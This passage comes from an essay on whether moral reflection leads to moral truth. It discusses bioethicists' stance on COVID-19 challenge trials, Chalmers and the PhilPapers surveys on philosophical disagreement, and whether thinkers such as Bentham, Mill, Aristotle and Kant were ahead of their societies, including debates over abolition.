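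Scholars publish arguments, ethics committees decide whether particular studies may proceed, and regulators set the rules and decide what evidence a vaccine needs. People in these roles have different incentives. A committee member who approves a trial in which a volunteer dies may have to explain herself to the volunteer's family, a court and the press. If she rejects the trial and this delays a vaccine, nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay. She might therefore vote against a trial she thinks is right. Her vote would then be poor evidence of her moral judgement and no evidence that thinking about ethics had misled her.

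Scholars still share some responsibility for these institutions. One reader replied to Kalish that bioethics works almost entirely as a veto on research, and noted that Albert Jonsen, a professor of bioethics, sat on the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the 1970s document on which American rules for human research still rest. Scholars who believed the rules were causing deaths could have said so more loudly. Kalish accepts this as the most credible form of the complaint, but he doubts that ethics committees would disappear or become bolder without bioethicists.

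An earlier case suggests that concern for protecting participants can also affect the judgement of scholars on official panels. In February 2017, an American ethics panel concluded that the likely benefits of a challenge trial for Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects, didn't yet justify the risks. In reflections later published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, members of the panel observed that people had come to associate research ethics mainly with protection. Miller and Lyerly, bioethicists who helped write the panel's report, asked others to scrutinise its analysis and correct any mistaken judgements. They also stressed that new facts could change the conclusion, since smaller and less predictable Zika outbreaks had made ordinary field trials harder to run.

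It isn't clear which of these groups did most to prevent COVID-19 challenge trials. Drug companies may have had little interest in them once field trials had begun, and some scientists doubted that a trial on healthy young adults would show how well a vaccine protected frail older people. Caplan says only that bioethicists' opposition was the most important factor "as far as I can tell". His claim that the profession did more harm than good needs much stronger evidence.

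### What a gap between experts and the public would prove

Even if better surveys did show that bioethicists had been much more opposed to challenge trials than the public was, Gregg argues that such gaps are to be expected and are often desirable. Bioethicists, he says, know more about ethical theory and medicine, can be more objective, rely on research and have practice in balancing competing values. He thinks bioethicists who bend to public opinion to win trust are doing "poor bioethics". He would give the public's view more weight once people have learned the relevant facts and discussed the competing arguments.

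Gregg is right that disagreeing with the public isn't a mistake in itself. But he gives no evidence that bioethicists are more objective, and moral philosophers, many of whom have similar training, are about as easily swayed by order and wording as other academics. He also accepts that experts can overlook things the public knows from experience. His argument explains why we should expect bioethicists and the public to disagree, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

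If half of the public and 15% of bioethicists think it is permissible to pay people for their organs, which group is more accurate depends on whether it is in fact permissible. Caplan can call bioethicists' views bad only because he already believes that consenting adults may take such risks. Many people share this moral premise, but it isn't a finding of the surveys.

Factual mistakes are easier to identify. If bioethicists predicted without evidence that a challenge trial would destroy trust in vaccines or attract mainly poor volunteers, we can fault them without settling any moral question. Caplan also made factual mistakes when he said that a challenge trial could establish safety in a month and treated every death during the wait as preventable. Eyal remarks that bioethicists are typically doctors, lawyers, philosophers or theologians, and have no special knowledge of what makes the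 public trust vaccines. Consulting social scientists on such questions would have helped them more than reflecting for longer.

The dispute is also a poor test of reflection because many bioethicists had hardly thought about challenge trials. None of the people Kalish spoke to had both heard of the proposal for these trials and thought about it extensively. The public had thought about it even less, and Broockman and colleagues' participants spent a median of under three minutes reading about the trials and answering the main questions. Broockman and colleagues suggest that longer discussion might increase support, because a British study that held focus groups with 57 young people found even stronger approval. But the focus groups had different members and read different material, so the extra discussion may not explain the stronger approval.

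A fairer test would compare bioethicists who had studied challenge trials closely with those who hadn't, and would ask both groups about the facts as well as the ethics. Eyal and Solbakk both studied such trials closely and reached opposite conclusions. Eyal also mentions ethicists who were among the first to support COVID-19 challenge trials but later worried about public trust.

If Kalish's small sample resembles the profession, bioethicists mostly agreed with the public. That undermines the accusation that they judged worse, but it will also disappoint anyone who expected training in ethics to improve people's judgment. They may have agreed because the question was easy and most people already had the right answer. In that case, training could still have affected what bioethicists did next, for example by leading them to press regulators to act, but few seem to have done so.

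## Whether philosophy converges on answers

If careful reflection leads towards moral truth, people who spend their careers reflecting should agree more over time, even if they started far apart. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether this has happened across philosophy. He thinks philosophers have made several kinds of progress, but he argues that they have not, on a large scale, converged on the truth about the big questions, such as whether there is a god, how the mind relates to the body, and what the fundamental moral principles are.

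### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers counts convergence in philosophy as large if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved in the same period. He looks only at questions that people considered big at the start of that period. Today's big questions would be an unfair sample, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big.

Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that philosophers have not converged on a large scale on any answers to the big questions. The second is that if they haven't, then they haven't converged on a large scale on the true answers either. The second premise could be false, though it sounds like a truism, because "large" here means as much as in the sciences. It would be false if scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers had converged weakly on truths, which Chalmers reasonably thinks is unlikely.

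Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing two lists of problems. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 unsolved problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and Chalmers says that philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems and have come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert was setting research problems for specialists, while Russell was introducing beginners to puzzles that had already gone unsolved for centuries. But it is hard to think of a list of philosophical problems from that time that has been solved to the same extent as Hilbert's.

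Chalmers grants that there has been some convergence, for example towards atheism. If we assume optimistically that such changes were towards the truth, he thinks perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

### The PhilPapers surveys

Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 to find out how far contemporary philosophers agree. They invited about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and 931 took part. Each of the 30 questions offered two to four positions. Respondents could accept or lean towards a position, or give another answer. Only one position, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the leading position had less than 60%.

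*What do philosophers believe?* (2014) also reports that when philosophers were asked to predict the results of its survey of their profession, their predictions were quite inaccurate. Philosophers' impressions of what most of their colleagues think are therefore a poor substitute for a survey.

A second survey, in 2020, went to 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives both surveys' results for normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right, and for metaethics. Virtue ethics, the third main theory alongside deontology and consequentialism, starts from what a person of good character would do. The 2020 figures for the three theories count only people who chose a single theory.

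| Position | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 26% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 25% |
| Another answer, several answers or none | 32% | 34% |
| | | |
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |
| Another answer or none | 16% | 12% |

Virtue ethics seems to have risen from third place to first, and realism to have gained ground. But the researchers warn against comparing these headline figures. The second survey covered many more departments, made it easier to endorse several theories at once, and left out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue. Counting those people among the other answers, as in 2009, only lowers realism from 62% to 60%. The wider range of departments could have a much larger effect. The surveys therefore don't show that individual philosophers changed their minds. In both years, though, a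 majority favoured realism, and no theory of right action was the sole choice of even three philosophers in ten.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Disagreement limits how accurate a group can be. Suppose that a question has several possible answers that exclude one another, and that a share *p*₁ of the group holds the first answer, *p*₂ the second, and so on. At most one answer is true. If it is answer *i*, the share of people who are right is *pᵢ*, and if none of the answers is true, nobody is right. In every case,

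average accuracy ≤ the largest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …

In 2009 the most popular theory of right action was deontology, chosen by 26% of the philosophers surveyed. If one of the three theories is true, then at most 26% were right. Some of the others had no view, so it is fairer to consider only the 68% who chose one of the three. The next table shows what share of this group would be right if each theory were true, with the equivalent figures for 2020.

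| True theory | Share right in 2009 | Share right in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 38% | 30% |
| Consequentialism | 35% | 32% |
| Virtue ethics | 26% | 38% |

In both years, at most 38% of those who chose a theory could have been right, so at least 62% chose a false one. If we thought all three theories equally likely to be true, we would expect a third of these philosophers to be right, the same as if they had chosen at random. But we would expect this however their answers were split, even if they all chose the same theory, so the split doesn't show that philosophers do no better than chance.

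The calculation assumes that the theories exclude one another, which many philosophers doubt. In 2020 about 15% gave a combined answer. The share endorsing each theory, alone or in combination, was 37% for virtue ethics, 32% for deontology and 31% for consequentialism. If duties, outcomes and character all matter, supporters of each theory hold part of the truth, and the profession is closer to it than the table suggests.

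Philosophers can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. In 2009, 68% said they would divert the trolley to save five people, far more than accepted any one theory. The limit on accuracy applies to each question separately, so as many as 68% could be right about this case, even though far fewer could be right about the theory behind it. The limit doesn't apply on constructivist views that let the correct answer vary from person to person.

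### Why arguments rarely settle a big question

Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations that hardly anyone in their field would dispute. Chalmers thinks philosophers rarely reach strong conclusions from premises this widely accepted, because their arguments nearly always include a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much.

Critics of utilitarianism, for example, appeal to Thomson's case of the doctor who could kill one patient to save five. A utilitarian can accept that the doctor should kill, or adopt two-level utilitarianism, the view that people should usually follow ordinary moral rules because this has better results than calculating case by case. Either way, she learns what her view commits her to but remains a utilitarian. Chalmers says that such arguments lead to "sophisticated disagreement", because they replace crude versions of a theory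 with refined ones.

New methods haven't changed this. A philosopher who uses brain scans or experiments needs a further premise to get from the data to a philosophical conclusion, and that premise is often as controversial as the conclusion. Singer's argument from Greene's scans, for example, needed the premise that it makes no moral difference how close one is to the victim.

Chalmers considers several deeper explanations. The most popular among philosophers is that once they find a way to settle a question, it becomes part of a new science, as happened with much of physics and psychology, and philosophy keeps the questions that nobody can settle yet. This explains why the remaining questions are hard, but not what makes each of them hard. For instance, it doesn't explain why the relation between mind and body is still unsettled after psychology became a science.

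Chalmers thinks several explanations for the lack of convergence in philosophy may each be partly right, but that even together they are incomplete. In some areas, there may be no truth to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy for this explanation in ethics, but it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true. Some disputes may continue because people use words differently, though he finds this implausible for many moral questions. Distance from clear data may matter too, but scientists often agree on theories about the distant past, which are also far from direct observation. Academic careers may reward disagreement, but scientists have careers too. Evolution may have left humans poorly equipped for philosophy, but it didn't prepare anyone for abstract mathematics either.

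These explanations have different implications for moral reflection. If human minds are badly suited to moral questions, we should trust reflection less. If the answers depend on people's values, we would expect continued disagreement, and it may involve no mistake. If settled questions move to other fields, reflection may have a better record than it appears to have within philosophy departments. Whether fish feel pain, for example, is now mainly a question for biologists. Chalmers leaves open whether people can answer the remaining questions with better methods, or whether that would take enhanced humans or more intelligent artificial beings.

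### Pessimists and optimists

The American philosopher Eric Dietrich goes further than Chalmers and denies that philosophy makes any progress. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton include him among those who complain that philosophical theories never go away. No serious physicist still accepts Aristotle's physics, but many philosophers defend versions of his philosophical views. Virtue ethics, which owes much to Aristotle, drew more support than its rivals in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. But an old theory may survive because it is true, so its survival is evidence of failure only if philosophers should have rejected it by now.

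According to Helton's *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2022), the philosopher Jason Brennan supposes that philosophy cannot produce knowledge without convergence. The survey figures give some support to this pessimism. If a student with no view about ethics studies it and adopts one of the three theories, with the same probabilities as the philosophers who chose one, her chance of choosing the true theory is at most 38%. She is therefore more likely to acquire a false belief than a true one. The figures give her no reason to expect to do better than the professionals.

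Chalmers agrees that a community this divided doesn't collectively know the answer, but he thinks individuals still might. For example, he would know that he is conscious no matter how many of his colleagues denied it. Some moral beliefs may be as secure, such as the belief that torturing people for fun is wrong, but it is much harder to claim this for a whole theory of right action.

Optimists dispute how much philosophers disagree. Daniel Stoljar, an Australian philosopher, argues that people overlook solved problems because new ones inherit their names. He thinks philosophers have solved the mind-body problem that Descartes faced, and widely agree on the solution, but now work on a different problem that they call by the same name. Another of his examples consists of three claims that can't all be true:

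1. There are facts about what words mean.
2. If there are such facts, facts about behaviour settle all of them.
3. If there are such facts, facts about behaviour don't settle all of them.

Stoljar says philosophers have shown that the second claim is false, and he counts this as solving the problem. This is a real result, but it leaves open what does settle the facts about meaning, so someone who wanted a positive theory of meaning could accept everything Stoljar says and still be disappointed.

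Bryan Frances, another optimist, points out that philosophers focus on what they disagree about and say little about what they all accept, which could make the profession look much less accurate than it is. Suppose philosophers unanimously accept 900 moral claims and split evenly over another 100. Their average accuracy can be at most 50% on the disputed claims, but it can be as high as 95% over all 1,000. Frances is probably right that surveys exaggerate disagreement in this way. But most philosophers thought that cruelty is wrong before they studied philosophy, and such agreement is no evidence that reflection helped. Optimists about reflection need examples of people who disagreed at first and came to agree by reasoning.

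### Progress while disagreement grows

Dellsén and colleagues argue that the two sides often talk past each other because they haven't defined progress. They borrow four accounts from the philosophy of science, on which a field progresses by getting closer to the truth, solving problems, gaining knowledge or gaining understanding. Disagreement most clearly threatens progress if progress means gaining knowledge. If equally competent and well-informed colleagues reject someone's view, she may no longer be justified in holding it, and many philosophers think knowledge requires justification. On accounts that don't require justification, people can make progress even if their colleagues disagree with them.

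*How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress (in Philosophy)?* argues that progress can happen even while disagreement grows. Suppose all 100 members of a profession accept a false moral theory, and then 40 of them discover the true one. Support for the leading view has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the share of members who are right has risen from zero to 40%. If the majority later wins the 40 back, agreement returns to 100% and the share who are right falls back to zero.

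Dellsén, Lawler and Norton concede that while people disagree, we often can't tell which changes are improvements. Someone who knew only that the profession had split 60 to 40 could not tell whether the minority had found the truth or abandoned it. The optimist Herman Cappelen compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin, who have collectively found it as soon as one of them has. But the searchers can recognise gold. If one moral philosopher has found the true theory, her colleagues can't see that it is true just by looking at it, and a member of the public who wants moral guidance doesn't know whom to ask. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton's point therefore does more to defend the claim that progress is possible than to help anyone benefit from that progress.

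### Why philosophers rarely build on each other's results

Scientists make progress partly by relying on results they haven't checked themselves. Ross (2026) argues in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* that philosophers have copied the sciences' division of labour without this trust. Consequentialists, for example, have to ask which consequences matter, then what makes a life go well, then how to measure that, and each question produces its own specialised papers. This division would make sense if philosophers could combine the answers into an answer to the original question. But they are notoriously reluctant to accept a claim just because a colleague has published it, and most publications seem to add to the disagreement.

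Some philosophers think this reluctance is appropriate. *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (2025) discusses Ernest Sosa's view that the humanities, including philosophy, have their own kind of knowledge, a firsthand insight that people gain by working things out for themselves. If that is the aim, a philosopher who borrows a colleague's conclusion hasn't achieved it. But nobody can work everything out for herself in a field with thousands of published papers.

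The risk of error also grows as a moral argument relies on more published results. If it relies on ten, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 11%. Chemists have the same problem, but they can repeat a doubtful measurement before relying on it, while a philosopher who doubts a colleague's premise can usually only think about it again.

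Ross proposes looking for progress in small research communities instead of the whole profession. People who already share assumptions and methods can reasonably rely on each other. For instance, welfare economists and philosophers who agree that only well-being matters can use each other's work on how to measure it. If its assumptions are true, such a community might answer a big question even though most of the profession rejects the answer. Ross suggests that many big questions may already have answers in this sense.

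This plausibly explains how some philosophers could know the truth, but it doesn't raise the limit on accuracy. If ten communities of equal size give incompatible answers, at most 10% of their members are right. Ross accepts that any particular philosopher probably belongs to a community that is wrong, but adds that her work might still help others get it right. Trust within a community may also spread errors as efficiently as truths, since its members have agreed not to keep questioning the assumptions on which everything else depends.

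### Whether agreement should be the goal

Grace Helton doubts that an ideal philosophical community would converge. In a later version of her paper, Helton (2024) imagines two large communities that have each done philosophy for centuries. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the fundamental questions. For example, they might all think that morality is entirely about optimising pleasure, and argue only about which version of this view is best. In the other, each generation overturns the last one's assumptions. Helton thinks that something must have gone wrong in the first community, and that the second might be flourishing.

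Helton argues that there are two credible explanations of this reaction. Lasting agreement may really be a sign of a defect, such as closed-mindedness. Or our philosophical methods may be so inadequate that we can't imagine how anyone could reach agreement using them well. On the second explanation, we are in a "pre-philosophical era", and no amount of work with these methods would produce philosophical knowledge. She finds this so unappealing that she prefers to give up convergence as an ideal, at least in some areas of philosophy.

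But an unappealing conclusion may still be true, and Chalmers's comparison with the sciences gives some reason to take this one seriously. The reaction to the first community may also depend on not knowing how its members came to agree. Mathematicians all accept that there are infinitely many primes, and we don't think they are closed-minded, because we know they have a proof. A community that had found equally good arguments in ethics might not seem defective either.

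Her proposal is also hard to reconcile with the hope that reflection leads people to an independent moral truth. If philosophers gave incompatible answers forever, and no answer ever had majority support, most of them would always be wrong. They might understand the options extremely well, and their debates might protect them from dogmatism. But a realist who wants people to have true moral beliefs has to hope that they eventually agree.

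### Ethics and the other branches

The 2009 survey suggests that philosophers are about as divided on ethics as on other philosophical questions, though people often assume ethics is especially prone to disagreement. On the survey's six questions about ethics and politics, the leading answer averaged 48% support, compared with 49% on the other 24. The 48% average combines very different questions, from the trolley case (68%) to the choice between moral theories (26%). The lowest figure outside ethics was also 26%, on the nature of time. The comparison is rough, because the questions offered different numbers of answers and the researchers didn't choose them at random.

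Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about theory. In 2020, 82% of those who answered said abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances. They were more divided about food, where 48% accepted eating meat and other animal products, 27% favoured vegetarianism and 18% favoured veganism.

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, gives a reason for particular caution about agreement on practical questions. Like Kornblith, she stresses that people judge evidence in favour of what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters murder, and each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Smith cites evidence that more intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. She expects it to be worst on questions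 that people have strong opinions about before they study philosophy. These include many practical moral questions but few questions about the rules of modal logic.

A simple model shows what this bias could do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a share *q* of philosophers start with the right one, and after years of study 90% of people on each side keep the answer they started with while 10% switch. The share who end up right is

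0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*,

which is more than half only if *q* was more than half to begin with. The majority among trained philosophers would then tell us little except which side had the majority when they were students. Smith says that philosophers do sometimes abandon views they held strongly, and that such conversions are fairly rare. If people switched to the right answer more often than to the wrong one, study would help, but the final split alone can't show whether they did.

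The clearest cases of philosophers coming to agree through argument are ones where they agreed that a view is false. Most once thought that knowledge is justified true belief. Then in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, a person might look at a stopped clock at a moment when it shows the correct time. Nearly all philosophers now reject the old definition, but they haven't agreed on a replacement. Chalmers informally asked philosophers online for other arguments that nearly everyone accepts, and one of the suggestions from ethics was an argument like Thomson's against simple versions of utilitarianism.

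A result like this narrows the choice only slightly. Suppose exactly one of 20 rival moral theories is true, and all are equally likely. Refuting one raises the probability of each of the others from 5% to about 5.3%. Refuting ten raises it to 10%, but only if nobody introduces refined versions of the refuted theories, and somebody usually does. A utilitarian who gives up the simple version of her theory has one fewer false belief, but if deontology is true, her new theory is also false. She still learns more about which beliefs she can consistently hold together, which is useful even if constructivists are right that the correct answer depends on her own values.

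Chalmers mentions one possible positive result in ethics, that all people are equal. Philosophers once disagreed about this and now rarely do. But he adds that their agreement reflects a similar change in society, so it isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to philosophy.

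## Whether reflective thinkers were ahead of their societies' morals

A few philosophers held views on equality and several other questions that most people in their societies came to share only much later. If reflection leads towards moral truth, reflective people should have been ahead in this way more often than others. Admirers of philosophy usually cite Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as examples, while doubters cite Aristotle and Immanuel Kant as counterexamples.

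### Bentham and Mill

Around 1785 Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote more than 60 manuscript pages about sex between men, which English courts could then punish by hanging. In *Offences Against One's Self*, he rejected the charges that it weakened men, reduced the population and threatened marriage, partly by pointing out how common it had been in ancient Greece and Rome. He granted that most people found the act disgusting but denied that their disgust was a reason to punish anyone. The essay is the first known argument for decriminalizing sex between men in England. Bentham feared the public's reaction and never published it, and it first appeared in 1931. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967.

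Bentham also argued in 1789 that the law should protect animals, because what matters is whether they can suffer and not whether they can reason or talk. Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued that his contemporaries had stopped assigning people their place in life by birth, with royalty and women as the main exceptions, and that they had no good reason to make an exception of women. To those who said women were naturally unsuited to public life, he replied that nobody could know this, since no society had let them try. Two years earlier, as a member of Parliament, he had proposed giving some women the vote, and lost by 196 votes to 73. British women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

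Both men reasoned in ways that optimists recommend. Bentham checked factual claims and discounted a feeling unrelated to harm, while Mill pointed out an inconsistency in what his readers already believed.

### Aristotle and Kant

Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate well for themselves, so it is better for them to have a master. In the *Politics*, he mentions people who thought that slavery rested only on force and was therefore unjust, and he conceded that some people captured in war were not natural slaves. He had considered objections and adjusted his principle, much as reflective equilibrium recommends, but he still defended slavery.

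The historian of philosophy Julia Jorati finds that many philosophers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries still accepted some version of Aristotle's theory of natural slavery, and that Europeans commonly applied it to Black and indigenous people.

Kant's most famous principle requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. But in 1764 he dismissed a man's remark as stupid because the man was black, and he later ranked the races by ability. In 1795 he condemned slavery on the Caribbean sugar islands, and scholars disagree about whether he had given up the ranking by then. He was stricter about sex than many of his contemporaries. He considered masturbation a grave violation of one's duty to oneself, and in the late 1790s he proposed castration as the punishment for sex between men.

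Kant and Bentham considered the same question in the same period, each with a carefully worked-out moral theory, but Bentham wanted no punishment and Kant wanted mutilation. France had meanwhile dropped the offence from its criminal law in 1791. Its legislators were ahead of Kant and owed nothing to Bentham's essay, which was still unpublished.

### What a list of cases can show

Extending either list would not show whether reflection helps. Most of these writers belong on both lists. Bentham defended the use of torture in rare cases. Mill thought despotism a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians, and he worked for the East India Company for 35 years.

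Later readers also tend to remember the writers they agree with. Suppose ten of a country's 200 moral philosophers, or 5%, oppose a practice that later generations condemn. If readers still know half of those ten but only a tenth of the other 190, they will know five opponents and 19 others, so about 21% of the philosophers they know will have opposed the practice. If 5% of bakers also opposed it, philosophers were no more likely than bakers to be ahead of their time, but readers can't make that comparison because they haven't read what bakers thought.

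People who did write have been neglected too. Enslaved and formerly enslaved Black authors of the eighteenth century used philosophical ideas to argue for abolition, but historians of philosophy have largely ignored these debates, according to Progressive Geographies' *Julia Jorati, Slavery and Race* (2025). Mill's reputation also draws attention away from other people's work. He credited many of his ideas about women to his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, and about 1,500 women signed the women's suffrage petition he presented in 1866.

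Luck can produce an impressive record too. Suppose a writer rejects common opinion on ten questions, and later generations have an independent 20% chance of agreeing with him on each. He has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of looking ahead of his time on at least one question, and about a 32% chance on three or more. Bentham's successes don't look random, because he derived them from one principle, but this also means that they aren't independent. If later opinion happened to move towards his principle, he would have been ahead on many questions at once without any special insight.

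In all of these examples, we judge past thinkers by present values. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) asks how we would know whether moral change is moral progress, and being early to a change doesn't show that it was progress. In 1910 many educated reformers supported eugenics and thought themselves ahead of the public. If opinion had continued in that direction, we would now consider them pioneers. Bentham's reputation could also change, since a future society of vegetarians might see him as morally blind. In the passage where he argued for protecting animals, he also said that we may eat them because a quick death leaves them no worse off.

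### A fairer test

For a fairer test, researchers could choose the questions before looking at anyone's answers, and include some on which opinion later reversed, such as eugenics. They could then compare everyone who taught moral philosophy at certain universities in, say, 1780, including those nobody reads now, with clergymen, lawyers and doctors of the same age, sex and education. The people classifying each text shouldn't know who wrote it, and they should record silence about slavery as silence, rather than as opposition.

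Even if the philosophers came out ahead, reflection might not be the reason, because unconventional people may be more likely to take up philosophy. Letters and diaries that show people changing their minds as they studied would be better evidence that reflection was the cause. The test would still rely on present values to decide who was ahead. Researchers could reduce this problem by also scoring factual claims, such as Aristotle's claim that some people can't deliberate.

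Nobody seems to have run a test like this. *Attempt at understanding the role of moral philosophy in moral progress*, a project that took its two researchers about eight hours, examined whether philosophers invent new moral ideas or mostly make existing ones respectable. They found, on evidence they describe as weak, that philosophers seem to have contributed important new ideas about women's rights but mainly supported existing ideas about animals.

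### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people who want to understand moral improvement should pay less attention to philosophers. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that people do moral inquiry together in the world and can't complete it from an armchair. She regards moral principles as rules that everyone could accept, and thinks philosophers are too small and unrepresentative a group to be well placed to know what other people can accept. She adds that powerful people are biased towards rules that benefit them, and that they have had most of the leisure and freedom to philosophise.

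Anderson's example of such bias is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who is usually listed among the pioneers. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because their rights were being violated. He thought enslaved people's rights were being violated too, but he proposed a scheme that would have kept many of them enslaved for decades, because he feared that sudden freedom would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. Anderson infers that he took the rights of white women more seriously. The comparison doesn't prove bias, because his economic fears could justify the difference in timing if they were correct. Still, it is odd that he gave slaveholders' losses so much weight against a right he recognised.

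Anderson thinks the resistance of enslaved people corrected errors that argument alone did not. American slaveholders argued at length that their slaves were happier than the wage workers of the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. Others broke tools, left plantations without permission or published accounts of what they had suffered. These acts showed that they did not accept the rules, which Anderson considers direct evidence that the rules were wrong. She adds that the powerful can ignore criticism until somebody disrupts their normal life, as American civil rights protesters did with boycotts and strikes.

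Someone who rejects her account of morality can't draw the same conclusion so directly. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people could accept, mass resistance shows only that people object. But it is still excellent evidence that enslaved people were not content, and slaveholders had based much of their case on the claim that they were.

The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses Anderson's work, notes that movements can be reactionary as well as progressive. Anyone who credits moral improvement to movements therefore needs a way to tell which ones improved anything. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change by the process that produced it, so that we don't just assume our present values are right. A change is more likely to be progress if it came from reducing bias or from what she calls "experiments in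 living", in which people find out what happens when they live by different rules. She compares this to how medical researchers trust a trial more if neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug.

This is a better approach than counting how often past thinkers agreed with us. But researchers can find out independently whether a drug works, which is partly how they know that blinding a trial removes error. In ethics, people have to decide that self-interest is a bias and that sympathy isn't, and a defender of aristocracy might disagree.

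Anderson's evidence is most persuasive on what reformers overlooked. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery ended. In all three, freed people contested their terms of work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. By present standards, these abolitionists were right about slavery, but they had not worked out what freedom would require.

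The treatment of animals is a harder case for Anderson. Animals can't organise, petition or explain their objections, yet countries have passed laws against cruelty to them, so improvement doesn't always have to come from those whom a practice wronged.

### Buchanan and Powell on wider moral concern

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell regard the animal case as especially encouraging because the pressure for change came from outside the group that was suffering. In their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they try to explain when people extend moral concern to outsiders. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of certain water fleas. The fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect traces of predators in the water where they develop, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell argue that people who grow up among signs of disease,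 scarcity or attack by other groups similarly tend to develop a morality that excludes outsiders, while people in safer conditions can develop a more inclusive one.

They call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning it will probably become widespread and stable only where life is fairly secure. It can shrink again if harsh conditions return, or if leaders persuade people that they have. As evidence, they cite research linking economic downturns to racism, and experiments in which people from developed market economies were much more likely to divide money fairly with a stranger than people from societies with little trade.

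If this is right, the conditions in which people reflect may matter as much as how well they reason. A philosopher who grew up amid plague and raids might start from the intuition that strangers don't matter, and careful reasoning could leave that intuition in place. Buchanan and Powell claim only that security makes wider concern possible, not that it is enough. They need this qualification because Britain's slave trade was at its height in the late eighteenth century, when the country was richer and safer than ever before.

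What people do with the opportunity depends partly on their ability to examine the rules they follow, change them and act on the change. Buchanan and Powell call this ability open-ended normativity, and it is close to moral reflection. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, a review of their book, Gibbard is largely convinced that such judgements helped to cause changes like abolition and weren't just a by-product of other forces. But he points out that people can change their norms for the worse as well as the better, and that we still need to explain why people find some moral thoughts plausible and not others. Without that explanation, we can use the theory to predict when reflection will have influence, but not whether it will lead people towards the truth.

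### Consistency arguments in the British campaign

Defenders of reflection can reply that movements need reasons as well as pressure, and that they often argue from consistency, urging people to apply a principle they already accept to a case they have ignored. The British campaign against the slave trade, which began in earnest in 1787 and won in Parliament in 1807, is a good test of this. Its emblem showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Anyone who agreed that he was, and that it is wrong to enslave an innocent man, had to condemn the trade to be consistent.

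But as Maria and Tom found with meat, people can escape a contradiction by giving up either of the conflicting beliefs. A defender of the slave trade could say that Africans weren't rational enough to have the same rights, or that the captives were prisoners from just wars whom slavery had spared from death. Similarly, Anderson argues that appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule settled little between American abolitionists and slaveholders because both sides accepted the principles but disagreed about how they applied.

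Buchanan and Powell report that British campaigners, as well as repeating the principle, organised speaking tours and paid for books in which freed Africans demonstrated their rationality to the public. They also distributed drawings of conditions on slave ships. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that critics had by then made the story about just wars look like a convenient fiction. The consistency argument became harder to escape because people had evidence against the usual replies to it. This supports the optimists' view that reflection can correct moral beliefs when some of the mistakes behind them are factual.

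The timing supports them less. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest that applied the Golden Rule to slavery. Quakers in the region did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, quoted in Crooked Timber's *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)*, found that the arguments against duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery were also well known before those practices ended.

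Brown thinks that many people in Britain already felt slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as people today who are uneasy about factory farming still buy meat. In his view, this changed because the American Revolution divided the political elite, and each side began to blame the other for slavery. If he is right, abolition is better evidence about what makes people act on their moral beliefs than about how they come to hold true ones. He also doubts that abolition was inevitable. 80,000 Hours, summarising another interview with him, reports that no earlier campaign against slavery had lasting success. Brown says other countries abolished it only under the influence or pressure of the British Empire. Haiti, where enslaved people won their freedom by revolt, looks like an exception, but otherwise his claim weakens Huemer's inference from the number of societies that came to share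 liberal values.

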